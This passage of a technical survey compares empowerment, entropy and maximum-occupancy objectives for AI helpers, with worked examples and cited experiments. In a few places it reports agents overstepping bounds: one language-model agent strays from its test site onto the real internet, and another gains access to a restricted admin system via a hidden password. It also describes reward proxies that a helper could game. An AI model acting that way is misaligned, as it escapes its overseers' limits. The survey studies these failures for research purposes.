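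If people had no preference, a split of at least 14 to 4 in Empower's favour would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. The result for relevance could easily be chance. Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms but less than two percentage points higher in absolute terms, and participants rejected more than 90% of suggestions from either assistant. Multiplying the acceptance rate by the number of suggestions gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant. Participants deleted less text per accepted suggestion with Empower, but its suggestions were about half as long.

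The results fit the idea that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves decisions to them. They are weaker evidence that the predictability rule made the difference. An assistant that simply made fewer and shorter suggestions might have pleased people as much, but the study did not test one. The researchers measured what participants accepted, deleted and preferred, and do not report whether participants solved the problem more often or faster.

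Preference is also a doubtful measure of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that, in real conversations with language models, users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Empower's participants may well have had more control over their programs, but their preference alone is not enough to show it.

### Measuring the control of language-model agents

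The estimator behind ESR can also measure how much control an AI agent itself has. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies it to agents that act through text, such as a language model that browses websites. This version, called EELMA, mainly adds a language model that turns descriptions into lists of numbers, so that two sentences describing the same situation get similar lists. The agents in these experiments don't help anyone, but the results show how reliable the measure is outside simple games.

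In a text-based grid and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where exact calculation is possible, EELMA's estimates closely followed the true effective empowerment, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When the researchers described the same states in varied language, direct counting became unreliable, but EELMA remained reliable. In the grid, removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting cut the agents' effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

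Song and colleagues then tested four older models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of realistic websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher effective empowerment also did better at their tasks, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. There was no such relationship on the shopping site. Its tasks required reasoning about prices, which an agent may get wrong even if it can reach every page.

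Other failures came from control that was real but useless. The model Qwen2.5 32B left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts at the Reddit tasks. It reached many different pages, which raised its estimated empowerment, but it did badly at the tasks. In a test of customer-service agents for a shop, the smallest models had the highest estimated empowerment because they invented invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. A helper rewarded for a person's empowerment, measured this way, could likewise give the person a tool that produces many different error messages.

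The measure did pick out one important kind of event, an agent gaining access to a restricted system. In a version of a shop's administration site that required a login, the agent had to find the password on a hidden page. Typing a valid password had an estimated empowerment of 0.15 bits, compared with −0.11 for an invalid one. (The estimate can be negative because it only approximates mutual information, which cannot.) Song and colleagues suggest monitoring agents for such jumps, which could reveal that an agent has gained access to something even if nobody listed the dangerous actions beforehand.

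One way to keep agents from seeking useless control is to count only their control over chosen parts of the state. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to maximise their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, counting only control over their inventory. If health counted too, an agent would get credit for being able to make itself ill. With this restriction, agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear. Empowerment can therefore now be maximised in large environments, at least when an agent maximises its own. But to choose which variables count, a helper must know something about what the recipient cares about, and goal-free help was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

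Without such a choice, a helper can prefer control that serves none of the recipient's goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this can happen even when empowerment is calculated exactly. For example, a panel with ten switches for ten coloured lights gives a person 10 bits of empowerment, while a single switch that opens a door gives them 1 bit. A helper that could install only one would choose the lights, even for someone who only wanted to leave the room. In simulations of random environments, they found that empowerment correlated with people's ability to attain their goals, but the measures they compared identified the same state as best only about half the time.

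## Can an agent that maximises its own action and state entropy behave altruistically?

The objectives described so far reward the helper for some feature of the recipient's situation. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) instead studies an agent that earns reward only for the variety of its own future actions and states. It proposes this *maximum occupancy principle* as a theory of why animals explore and play. The agent has no task, and it looks for food only because it can't do anything once it has starved. Other agents matter to it only because their positions are part of the state. Even so, in one simulation it left a fence open for a pet, which the paper describes as a basic form of altruism. However, this result depends on the pet moving at random.

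### The return and the best policy

At each step the agent earns the surprise of the action it took plus the surprise of the state that followed, each with its own weight:

α log₂(1/π(a|s)) + β log₂(1/p(s'|s,a)).

The *return* is the discounted sum of these rewards, and the value of a state is the average return from there:

V(s) = E[Σ γ^t (α H(A|s_t) + β H(S'|s_t,a_t))].

The first term is the agent's own action entropy and the second is the transition noise. The designer chooses the weights, with α above zero and β at least zero. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Boltzmann formula.)

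When both weights are 1, the reward for each step is the joint entropy H(A,S'|s) of the action and the next state, by the chain rule. In the earlier example of a person crossing a floor, this entropy was highest on ice. Franzmeyer and colleagues subtract the helper's action entropy from a similar joint entropy, whereas the maximum occupancy principle includes the agent's action entropy.

To find the best policy, write Q(s,a) for everything an action is worth apart from its own surprise:

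Q(s,a) = β H(S'|s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V\*(s').

V\* is the highest value any policy can achieve. The best policy and its value are then

π\*(a|s) = 2^(Q(s,a)/α) ÷ Σ_b 2^(Q(s,b)/α),

V\*(s) = α log₂ Σ_a 2^(Q(s,a)/α).

The policy is the Boltzmann formula again, with powers of 2 because entropy here is in bits. The agent's behaviour depends only on the ratio β/α. V\* appears on both sides of the value equation, since Q includes the values of later states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution, which can be found by starting from any guess and repeatedly substituting the result back into the equation.

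Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to either of two states with equal probability, the other always leads to a third state, and all three states have the same future value. If action entropy and state entropy both have a weight of 1, the first action is worth 1 bit more, so the agent takes it two thirds of the time and reaches each state with probability one third. If the state entropy weight β is 0, the agent ignores the transition noise and takes each action half the time.

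### Why entropy, and why the agent avoids death

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues justify their use of entropy by starting with an unknown function C(p), the credit an agent gets for a move that had probability p. A move is an action together with the state it leads to. The credit must depend only on p, fall as p rises, and have a continuous slope. The average credit for a two-step path must also equal the average for the first step plus the average for the second.

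The last condition restricts the choice of function the most. Two moves in a row with probabilities p and q have a joint probability of pq, so the credit for pq has to be the sum of the credits for p and q. Only positive multiples of log(1/p) meet all the conditions, and the average of log(1/p) is entropy. Mutual information does not meet the last condition, because the information between a path of actions and a path of states is not in general the sum of the information at each step.

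This proof shows how to measure occupancy, but it gives no reason why an agent should maximise it or why doing so should help anyone else. It gives actions and states equal weight because the probability of a move is the product π(a|s)p(s'|s,a). Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues add the adjustable weights afterwards, and by default their experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, which leaves out state entropy. This makes no difference in a deterministic environment, where transitions aren't random.

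The principle gives the agent a reason to stay alive. In these simulations a dead agent has one action, "stay", with one certain result, so it earns nothing from then on. A living agent that always had nine equally good moves would earn log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits per step, or 317 bits in total with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent therefore avoids death without an explicit penalty for dying.

In a grid of four rooms with food in the corners, the agent roamed through all the rooms while it had plenty of energy. When its energy was low, it headed for food with little or no randomness. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with a second agent rewarded mainly for surviving, and added enough random actions to the second agent's behaviour that both had the same average lifespan. The second agent spent most of its time near one food source.

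### The pet and the fence

In the pet experiment, the helper and a pet share a five-by-five grid. A fence can close off the middle column, which stops the pet but not the helper. The helper can open and shut the fence with a lever in the bottom left corner, but only while standing there. The pet picks one of its available moves at random at each step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues left out energy and death to keep the simulation simple. They set α to 1, varied β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran 70 simulations of 2,000 steps for each value.

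With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the right-hand side, where it had started. As β increased, the fence was open more of the time, reaching close to 100% at β = 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues interpret this as the helper giving up some of its own freedom of action, since it stops using the lever to shut the fence, and the pet gaining freedom as a result.

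At β = 0, the fence is half-open because the helper is indifferent to it. The fence doesn't restrict the helper, so its position has no effect on the helper's future actions. Working the lever is just another action available in that corner, so the helper opens and shuts the fence at random.

At β = 1, the helper loses very little entropy by giving up the lever. In the corner it can stay put, move to any of three neighbouring cells or work the lever, so giving up the lever leaves four options instead of five and lowers its entropy by at most log₂ 5 − log₂ 4 = 0.32 bits. A helper wandering at random would be in that corner in only about one step in forty. The gain from the pet's movement applies at every step. Averaged over a long random walk, the pet's next position has 2.4 bits of entropy when the pet can use only two columns and 2.8 bits when it has the whole grid. Keeping the fence open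 therefore adds about 0.4 bits per step, roughly fifty times the helper's average loss.

The gain comes entirely from the pet's randomness. Suppose the pet instead walks a fixed route, either on its side of the fence or, if the fence is open, across the whole grid. The state then determines the pet's next position, so the pet's movement adds no entropy, and a helper with β = 1 has no more reason to open the fence than one with β = 0. Now suppose there is a food bowl on the left. If the pet can reach the bowl, it goes straight there and stays; otherwise, it paces at random.

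| Pet's behaviour | Entropy of its next position, fence open (bits) | Entropy of its next position, fence shut (bits) | What a helper with β = 1 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 2.8 | 2.4 | Keeps the fence open |
| Follows a fixed route | 0 | 0 | Opens and shuts it at random |
| Goes to the bowl if it can, otherwise paces at random | 0 | 2.4 | Keeps the fence shut |

In the last row, the helper shuts in the pet that most needs the fence open. Entropic choice has the same problem when the recipient is decisive, but unlike the objective here, it doesn't also reward the helper for varying its own actions, which may have nothing to do with the pet.

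If the helper couldn't tell which of two bowls the pet wanted, the pet's first step would be uncertain and would add at most 1 bit of entropy. The uncertainty would disappear once the pet had set off, so the helper would earn very little for letting it finish the journey and much more from a pet that never arrived anywhere.

The experiment shows that an agent can give another agent more room even when its reward has no term that refers to the other agent. This may explain some animal behaviour. However, the experiment is much weaker evidence about helping than Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, because the pet had no task and so there was no independent way to tell whether the open fence helped it.

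### The attraction of noise

The same weight that leads the helper to free the pet also attracts it to places where nobody has any control. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues changed the four-room grid so that every action in one room moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell or left it in place, with equal probability. This is a version of the *noisy TV problem*, in which an agent that seeks unpredictability gets stuck watching static.

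In the middle of an ordinary room, an agent with nine equally good moves earns 3.17 bits per step. In the middle of the noisy room, it can still choose among nine actions, although they all do the same thing, and the random result adds 3.17β bits. With β = 1, the agent earns twice as much there. In the experiment, agents with a higher β spent more time in the noisy room.

A higher discount factor reduced the agent's attraction to the noisy room. An agent there can't reliably reach food, and if it starves it loses all its future entropy. A full energy store lasts 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away keeps 0.003% of its value, so starvation hardly affects the agent's choice. With 0.99 it keeps 37%, which gives the agent good reason to leave while it can.

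This safeguard is only partial, even for the agent itself. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also simulated a cart balancing a pole, whose motor sometimes failed in one half of the track. With a positive β, the agent spent more time in the unreliable half, and for some settings its life expectancy fell significantly. With β = 0, it avoided that half. A simulated four-legged robot was attracted to mild noise when β was positive, but with a low β it kept away from noise strong enough to knock it over.

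A far-sighted helper leaves the noisy room because it might otherwise starve, but it has no similar reason to protect a recipient from noise. If the unpredictable floor were on the pet's side of the fence, the helper would gain the extra entropy at no risk to itself.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β would approximate empowerment, since the agent would seek varied actions with predictable results. They did not test this. A negative β would remove the attraction to noise, but it would also reverse the result of the pet experiment. The helper can't control a pet that moves at random, so the pet's movements count as noise, and shutting the fence reduces that noise. The helper would therefore keep the pet enclosed to protect its own control over its surroundings.

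### Absolute and relative action entropy

The agent's preference for open spaces, and its avoidance of death, depend on how it measures action entropy. Researchers often use a relative measure, which compares the agent's policy with a default policy π₀ and penalises any departure from it:

Σ π(a|s) log₂(π₀(a|s)/π(a|s)).

If the default is to choose among the n available actions with equal probability, this equals H(A|s) − log₂ n, which is never more than zero. An agent that chooses uniformly at random scores zero in every state. For example, it gets 3.17 − 3.17 = 0 in an open cell with nine actions, 2 − 2 = 0 in a corner with four, and 0 − 0 = 0 when it is dead and can only stay put.

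The absolute measure, H(A|s), gives 3.17, 2 and 0 bits for the same three situations, so it favours states with many actions. With the relative measure and no task reward, the agent has no preference between the three, and its best policy is a random walk. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this agent in the four-room grid, it soon died.

The choice of entropy measure also affects whether an agent helps. A recipient that picks at random between two moves and one that picks at random among nine both score zero on relative action entropy, so a helper rewarded for the recipient's score would get no reward for opening a door for it.

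However, the absolute measure depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the lever had two identical handles and the designer counted each as a separate action, the helper would have six actions in the corner instead of five. It could then earn another 0.26 bits there without being able to do anything new. In the original grid, for example, the agent can't choose to walk into a wall, so it has fewer actions near one. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave it nine actions in every cell, its behaviour changed.

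One way to fix the relative measure is to use a default that gives the same nine actions equal probability in every state, even when the agent is dead. This subtracts the same 3.17 bits everywhere, so the agent behaves as it would with the absolute measure. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues object that the default would then include actions the agent can't take.

### Comparison with empowerment and free-energy agents

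Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that other theories of behaviour without external rewards produce agents that are too predictable. One of them is the *free energy principle*, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this principle, an organism acts to keep itself in the states it expects to be in, such as being fed and warm. *Active inference* is the method of choosing actions based on it. When an agent can see the whole state, it minimises the sum over future steps of

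E[log₂(1/q(s'))] − H(S'|s,a),

where q(s') is the probability that its preferences assign to state s'. The first term is high when the agent ends up in states it doesn't prefer. The second has a minus sign, so minimising the sum favours varied states, much as a positive β does. The sum contains no action entropy.

Without action entropy in the objective, the agent gains nothing by choosing at random, just as with an ordinary task reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use this to prove that the best policy is deterministic, except where actions tie. In the four-room grid, even a slight preference for a food location made the free-energy agent stay there.

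An agent that maximises its own empowerment also becomes predictable. In the grid, it went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. In the pole-balancing task, it kept the pole close to upright, while the maximum occupancy agent let the pole swing from side to side.

Kiefer disputes the contrast with active inference. In a fuller version of that theory, the agent also infers a probability for each possible plan and minimises a quantity that includes the negative entropy of those probabilities. This gives it a Boltzmann policy, which has some randomness. Kiefer also points out that the original experiments let agents see the whole state, whereas active inference is meant for agents that must infer what they can't see. These objections limit the proof to one version of active inference, but they don't show that the fuller version would explore as widely.

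Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tested this with agents that have incomplete information. Moreno-Bote also helped propose the maximum occupancy principle. The new grid has food sources in two opposite corners that run out and refill at random, and an agent can check a source only by standing on it. The maximum occupancy agent used β = 0, so it sought only action entropy. A parameter d set how strictly the active inference agent followed its best plan.

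Kiefer was right that active inference need not be deterministic. At d = 0.5, the active inference agent spread its time over the grid about as evenly as if it had spent equal time in each of 15 cells. At d = 10, the equivalent was 2 cells, but the agent lived longer. At d = 0.8, the two kinds of agent had similar action entropy and similar lifespans. Even then, the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent, so the randomness of their actions doesn't fully explain the difference in how they explore.

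The comparison with empowerment is less informative because the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, while the second food source was eight steps from the first. The researchers considered that a horizon of ten would take too much computation.

It is also unclear whether a helper should be this variable. A recipient can plan better when its helper stays by the switch than when the helper keeps moving around. Predictability is often an advantage in a helper, although Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues count it as a defect in a theory of animal behaviour.

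Kiefer also questions why the maximum occupancy agent avoids death. It does so because the simulation treats death as a state with no entropy. Kiefer argues that physical death is closer to the opposite, since a body becomes much more disordered as it breaks down. An agent that simply maximised entropy should therefore favour death. The maximum occupancy agent avoids it only because the designer has separated the agent from its environment and given it a set of actions to lose. On this view, both theories maximise entropy under the constraint that the agent continues to exist. This constraint is an explicit preference for certain states in active inference, but is implicit in the description of the environment under the maximum occupancy principle. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote largely agree, and say that the treatment of death in their model has a similar effect to an explicit preference for survival.

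The objection is strongest when β is positive. Suppose a simulation tracked the agent's remains, and they were equally likely to be in any of 1,024 arrangements at each step. At β = 1, the agent would then receive 10 bits of reward per step after death, about three times as much as it would get from choosing freely among nine moves. With β = 0, the remains would add no reward, and the agent would still avoid death because death would leave it with no actions.

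Whether a helper protects the recipient could therefore depend on how the simulation represents death. The action term covers only the helper's own actions, so the recipient affects the objective only through the state term, and only if β is positive. If a dead pet lies still, it adds no entropy, so the helper has a reason to keep it alive and moving. But the helper could get more reward by letting the pet die if the state also included the scattering of its remains.

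## Which entropy terms should be maximised, penalised or cancelled?

The objectives below all combine the same few entropies, so we can compare them term by term. The maximum occupancy principle rewards transition noise, while empowerment penalises it. The choice measures reward a helper for the variety of the recipient's future states, which noise increases. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) adds a *regularised* empowerment that penalises noise more heavily than ordinary empowerment does.

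In the table, a plus means the objective rises with the term, a minus means it falls, and a zero means the term does not appear. The brackets show whose actions the noise or joint entropy refers to.

| Objective | Recipient's action entropy | Helper's action entropy | State entropy | Transition noise | Joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate choice | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropic choice, given the helper's actions | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | + (helper) |
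| AvE's variance proxy | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Recipient's empowerment | 0 | 0 | + | − (recipient) | 0 |
| Recipient's empowerment, three-term form | + | 0 | + | 0 | − (recipient) |
| Regularised empowerment | 0 | 0 | + | −, with extra weight (recipient) | 0 |
| Maximum occupancy, β above 0 | 0 | + | 0 | + (helper) | 0 |
| Maximum occupancy, β below 0 | 0 | + | 0 | − (helper) | 0 |

The entropy terms in effective empowerment have the same signs as those in empowerment. AvE uses variance in place of an entropy. When both weights in the maximum occupancy principle are 1, its two terms add up to the joint entropy of the helper's action and the next state.

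Two rows describe the recipient's empowerment in different forms, because the chain rule gives more than one way to write mutual information. The sign of an entropy term therefore means little outside its formula. For example, an objective that only minimised joint entropy would favour a recipient who always did the same thing with the same result. The three-term form prevents this by also adding action entropy and state entropy.

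### Separating the recipient's control from noise

The noise terms in the table conflict less than their signs suggest, because they refer to different agents' actions. To a helper, the recipient's decisions are a kind of noise, since the helper's own action does not explain them. For a single step from a given state, the definition of mutual information gives

H(S'|A_helper) = I(A_recipient;S'|A_helper) + H(S'|A_helper,A_recipient).

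The left-hand side is entropic choice for one step. The mutual information on the right is the recipient's control over the next state, given what the helper does. The last term is the noise that neither agent's actions explain, such as the effect of a slippery floor.

Entropic choice rewards control and leftover noise equally. ESR, which estimates effective empowerment with neural networks, rewards only control. Regularised empowerment, with the helper's action held fixed, rewards control and penalises leftover noise. The maximum occupancy principle with a positive β rewards both and adds the helper's own action entropy. With zero weight on action entropy and a β of 1, the principle would reward the helper for the recipient's entropic choice at each step, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues require that weight to be positive.

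These objectives differ in how they treat leftover noise and the helper's own randomness, but all of them reward the recipient's control except maximum occupancy with a negative β. That objective penalises the recipient's control along with the noise, which is why it would keep the pet behind its fence.

### Three rooms

Suppose a person has four equally likely actions in each of three rooms. In the quiet room, each action always leads to its own distinct outcome. In the slippery room, each action leads to one of two equally likely outcomes that no other action can produce. In the stormy room, eight outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does. The values below are in bits.

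| Room | State entropy H(S') | Transition noise, H(S') given A | Joint entropy H(S',A) | Mutual information I(A;S') | State entropy minus twice the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slippery | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Storm | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | −3 |

State entropy is equal in the storm and the slippery room, and lower in the quiet room. Joint entropy is highest in the storm. Mutual information is lowest in the storm and equal in the other two rooms, because in both of them the outcome reveals exactly which action the person took. Only regularised empowerment, shown in the last column at the setting Heitzig and Potham prefer, ranks the quiet room above both others.

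A helper that could choose the room would therefore choose differently under each objective. If the aim is to give the person control, the storm is easy to rule out. Choosing between the quiet and slippery rooms is harder, because it depends on how much the person loses when an action has two possible results.

### The recipient's action entropy

The person's action entropy is 2 bits in all three rooms, so a helper rewarded for immediate choice would have no reason to prefer the quiet room to the storm. Immediate choice is useful mainly because it is easy to estimate, and in some games it rises with success. In the game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that the recipient's action entropy averaged 56.7% of its maximum when the recipient was doing well and 26.9% when the recipient was doing badly.

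In the foraging game, the recipient's action entropy was high when it could approach several apples and low when it had to wait beside one for a partner. Its measured choice could therefore be low just before it got what it wanted. A partner that comes to help collect the apple ends the wait, which may partly explain why this reward worked in foraging. But a partner could also raise the recipient's entropy by luring it away from the apple.

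More generally, rewarding recipient action entropy can reward indecision. Suppose a traveller at a junction has five possible actions, and a signpost shows which road leads to their destination. They take that road 92% of the time and each of the other four actions 2% of the time. Their action entropy is

0.92 × log₂(1/0.92) + 4 × 0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) = 0.56 bits,

out of a possible log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If the helper removes the signpost and the traveller then chooses at random, the entropy rises to 2.32 bits. The helper gains 1.76 bits by getting the traveller lost. It could gain as much by making the destination unreachable, because the traveller would then be indifferent between the roads.

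The measure also falls when the recipient cares more about the result. In the foraging experiment, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated action probabilities by applying the Boltzmann formula to the recipient's estimated action values. A larger difference in value between two actions therefore lowers the entropy, as a larger β does.

One reply is that the helper may not know which destination the traveller wants. Write G for the goal. Action entropy then has two parts:

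H(A) = I(A;G) + H(A|G).

Part of the entropy in people's actions reflects their different goals, and the rest is indecision. Suppose travellers are equally likely to want each of five roads, and each takes the right one 92% of the time. A helper that cannot see their goals sees them take all five roads equally often, for an entropy of 2.32 bits. Of this, 1.76 bits reflect the travellers' goals and 0.56 bits are indecision. If the helper removes the signposts and everyone guesses, the entropy is still 2.32 bits, but all of it is indecision. Because the total is unchanged, the helper no longer gains by removing the signposts, but it has no reason to leave them up either.

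Empower, the method for coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, uses entropy only to determine where a suggestion stops. Its training does not reward the assistant for making the programmer's next decision less predictable.

Action entropy is also a closer substitute for control in a text editor than in the storm. It exceeds mutual information by H(A|S'), the uncertainty about the action that remains once the result is known. In the storm this gap is the full 2 bits. A finished program usually still contains the words the programmer typed, so the text reveals most of their choices and the gap is small. (This is control over the text, which may matter more or less than control over what the program does.)

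### The helper's own action entropy

There are at least three ways to treat the helper's randomness: reward it, cancel it, or allow some of it as a precaution.

The maximum occupancy principle rewards a helper for the variety of its own behaviour, which gives it a second goal that competes with helping. If that variety earns more reward than the recipient's, the helper may leave the door switch and wander, as it would under plain state entropy. In the pet experiment, the conflict was mild because the helper lost very little by giving up the lever.

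Franzmeyer and colleagues cancel the entropy term for the helper's own randomness. This removes the incentive to wander, but the helper can still move erratically without penalty whenever this doesn't change where the recipient can go. People may mind this, because they have to plan around a helper whose next move they can't predict.

Heitzig and Potham prove that, under certain conditions, a helper that can make binding commitments does at least as well by announcing what it will do as by not doing so. The person in their proof is perfectly rational but thinks the helper might take any action it has not ruled out. A commitment corrects this belief and lets the person plan better. The helper becomes predictable even though its objective has no term for its own action entropy.

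Ordinary empowerment captures only part of this benefit. Suppose a helper unlocks one of two doors at random, and the person can either stay put or try a door without seeing which is unlocked. Their empowerment over which side they end up on is 0.32 bits, as with the sticking door. If the helper always unlocked the left door, the person's empowerment would rise to 1 bit. It would be 1 bit even if nobody had told them about the left door, because the formula uses the action probabilities that are best for the true situation. Maximising empowerment therefore rewards a helper for acting consistently, but not for telling the person what it does.

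Heitzig and Potham also want the helper to keep some randomness, as a precaution against flaws in its objective. Their helper chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is its estimate, in bits, of the long-term human power that would follow. A higher β makes it follow the estimate more strictly. The estimate could be wrong because the helper's world model is inaccurate or because the formula leaves out an important aspect of power. A helper that always took the top-rated action would exploit such errors fully.

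This precaution works best when the estimates are close. With β = 1, the helper chooses an action that looks 1 bit better than its only alternative two thirds of the time. If an error makes the action look 10 bits better, the helper chooses it 99.9% of the time. Randomness is also a problem when there are many bad actions. If one action is 3 bits better than each of 100 others, the helper with β = 1 chooses it with a probability of 8/108, or about 7%. Raising β increases this probability but weakens the protection against errors.

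The formula for this cautious helper has the same form as the best policy under the maximum occupancy principle, but the two helpers value different situations. Suppose the recipient would be equally well off whether the helper was in a place with nine possible moves or one with four. A maximum occupancy helper prefers the place with nine because its future action entropy counts as reward. Heitzig and Potham's helper gets no such reward, so its randomness affects its choices but not its goal.

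Caution conflicts with predictability, because a helper that randomises as a precaution is harder to predict. The proof about commitments assumes a helper that maximises its objective exactly and so does not randomise as a precaution. A helper could perhaps keep its promises and randomise only the rest of its behaviour, but the proof does not cover this.

### State entropy and joint entropy

State entropy is the easiest of the long-horizon measures to use because a helper can estimate it from a record of states alone. How well it substitutes for mutual information depends on how much the noise varies. If every room had 1 bit of noise, mutual information would be state entropy minus 1 bit everywhere, and both measures would rank the rooms the same way. Du and colleagues assume that noise is similar everywhere, so they use variance without subtracting anything. The three rooms violate this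 assumption because they have 0, 1 and 3 bits of noise.

The other weakness of plain state entropy is that it includes variety the helper creates for itself. Franzmeyer and colleagues have some indirect evidence about this. In the foraging game, they also used MEPOL, an existing exploration method, to train a helper to maximise the entropy of the states visited during an episode. Even with the best of six learning rates, the recipient collected far fewer apples with this helper than with one rewarded for the recipient's immediate choice.

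The result suggests that general variety is a poor guide to helping. It does not isolate the effect of cancelling the helper's own entropy, because the two helpers also used different learning algorithms and immediate choice was measured directly from a recipient that had already learned to forage with a partner.

Joint entropy is harder to defend as an objective for a helper. In the storm, it includes the person's 2 bits of action entropy, even though the actions have no effect, plus 3 bits of noise. The maximum occupancy principle uses joint entropy to measure everything that could happen to an agent, and it makes sense for that purpose. To be useful for helping someone act, it needs a correction, such as subtracting the helper's action entropy, as Franzmeyer and colleagues do.

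### The case for seeking noise

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give noise a positive weight because they are interested in agents that seek variety. They cite research in which people preferred a "noisy TV" under some conditions. People also put music on shuffle and read novels without looking up the ending, so a helper that removed every surprise would take away something many people want.

In the pole-balancing task, an agent with a positive weight (β = 1) spent the most time on the unreliable half of the track when the motor failed at an intermediate rate, rather than when it failed most often. This is partly because a motor that always fails is perfectly predictable, and uncertainty about whether it works is highest, at 1 bit, when it fails half the time.

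The stronger argument for a helper to give positive weight to entropy that its own actions do not explain is that it may be unable to tell noise from the recipient's decisions. If it penalised all of that entropy, it would have a reason to restrict the recipient. A helper that sees only states may do less harm by rewarding some useless noise than by penalising the recipient's free choices.

### The case for penalising noise

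Mutual information already subtracts noise once. Heitzig and Potham argue that this is not enough, because it gives a person no credit for being able to rely on a result. Their regularised empowerment is

max [I(A;S') − (ζ − 1) H(S'|A)],

where the maximum is over the person's action probabilities and ζ (zeta) is at least 1. Replacing I(A;S') with H(S') − H(S'|A) gives

max [H(S') − ζ H(S'|A)].

With ζ = 1 this is ordinary empowerment. With ζ = 2 it is H(S') − 2H(S'|A), the last column in the table of rooms. (Equal action probabilities achieve the maximum in all three rooms.) Each bit of noise therefore offsets ζ − 1 bits of control.

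The argument for a ζ above 1 starts from Heitzig and Potham's principle that a person gains power if their chance of attaining a hard goal falls and their chance of attaining an easier one rises by the same amount. For example, they consider a person who can choose between two certain outcomes more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses.

For example, one drinks machine has a button for tea and a button for coffee, and both always work. A second machine has one button that gives tea or coffee at random and another that gives soup or cocoa at random. The mutual information between button and result is 1 bit for both machines, but with ζ = 2, the first scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit and the second scores 2 − 2 = 0.

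However, if customers are equally likely to want each of the four drinks, both machines satisfy half of them on average. The first always satisfies those who want tea or coffee and never satisfies the others, while the second gives everyone an even chance of getting what they want. Average success therefore doesn't support preferring the reliable machine in this case, and the preference rests on a judgement about what power is. This preference is most convincing for people who can adapt their plans, since someone who knows that the first machine always gives tea can decide to have tea.

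Heitzig and Potham choose ζ = 2 for symmetry. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes. A person who can reliably choose any of them scores 3 bits, one who faces the same certain outcome whatever they do scores 0, and one in the storm scores 3(1 − ζ). Heitzig and Potham describe the storm as a case where nature has all the power, so they want its score to be as far below zero as the score for full control is above it, which requires ζ = 2. They add that this value makes the formula particularly simple. These are reasons of elegance, and a designer who cared less about reliability could reasonably pick 1.2.

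The size of ζ matters a great deal for people in unpredictable surroundings. Suppose someone on a busy street has 2 bits of control over where they go, while other people's movements add 3 bits of noise to the state. With ζ = 2, their score is 2 − 3 = −1. In an empty locked cell where nothing changes, their score is 0, so a helper rewarded for regularised empowerment alone would prefer them to be in the cell. Heitzig and Potham's full measure of power, which counts attainable goals, avoids this result because it always counts the present state as one attained goal, so its value never falls below zero.

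The penalty also depends on how finely the designer describes the world. Suppose the designer redraws the map of the slippery room, splitting each outcome into two equally likely ones. The state entropy rises from 3 bits to 4 and the noise from 1 bit to 2. Mutual information is still 2 bits, but the regularised score at ζ = 2 falls from 1 to 0, even though the person's situation hasn't changed. Of the measures that include the state, only mutual information is unaffected by this kind of irrelevant detail.

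The maximum occupancy principle with a negative β also penalises noise. With a weight of 1 on the agent's action entropy and β = −1, the three rooms score 2, 1 and −1. Like regularised empowerment, this ranks the quiet room above the slippery one, so it differs from ordinary empowerment even in a simple case. It gives the storm a higher score than regularised empowerment does because it still counts 2 bits for actions that have no effect. Kiefer accepts that a negative β is useful but thinks it departs from the spirit of the principle, which was to seek variety in states as well as actions.

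### Disagreements about purpose and about estimation

Some of these differences would disappear if helpers could observe more. A helper that records only where the person ends up sees eight equally common outcomes in both the storm and the slippery room, so it cannot tell that the person has 2 bits of control in one and none in the other. If it also records the person's actions, it can soon tell the two rooms apart.

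This explains much of the difference between the choice measures and empowerment. Franzmeyer and colleagues want a helper that learns only by watching how states change, so they accept a measure that includes leftover noise. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that the helper can see the recipient's actions, which allows ESR to leave the noise out. A helper that aims to increase control has little reason to use entropic choice when it can observe both states and actions and those actions have random effects.

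Estimation also helps explain why ESR uses effective empowerment. A helper can sample what the recipient does, but not what it would do under a better policy it has never followed. The dispute is also partly about purpose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents its measure as an advantage because it directs help towards what people actually try to do. A designer who wants to protect options that people have not yet used would prefer the original definition, even if it were harder to compute.

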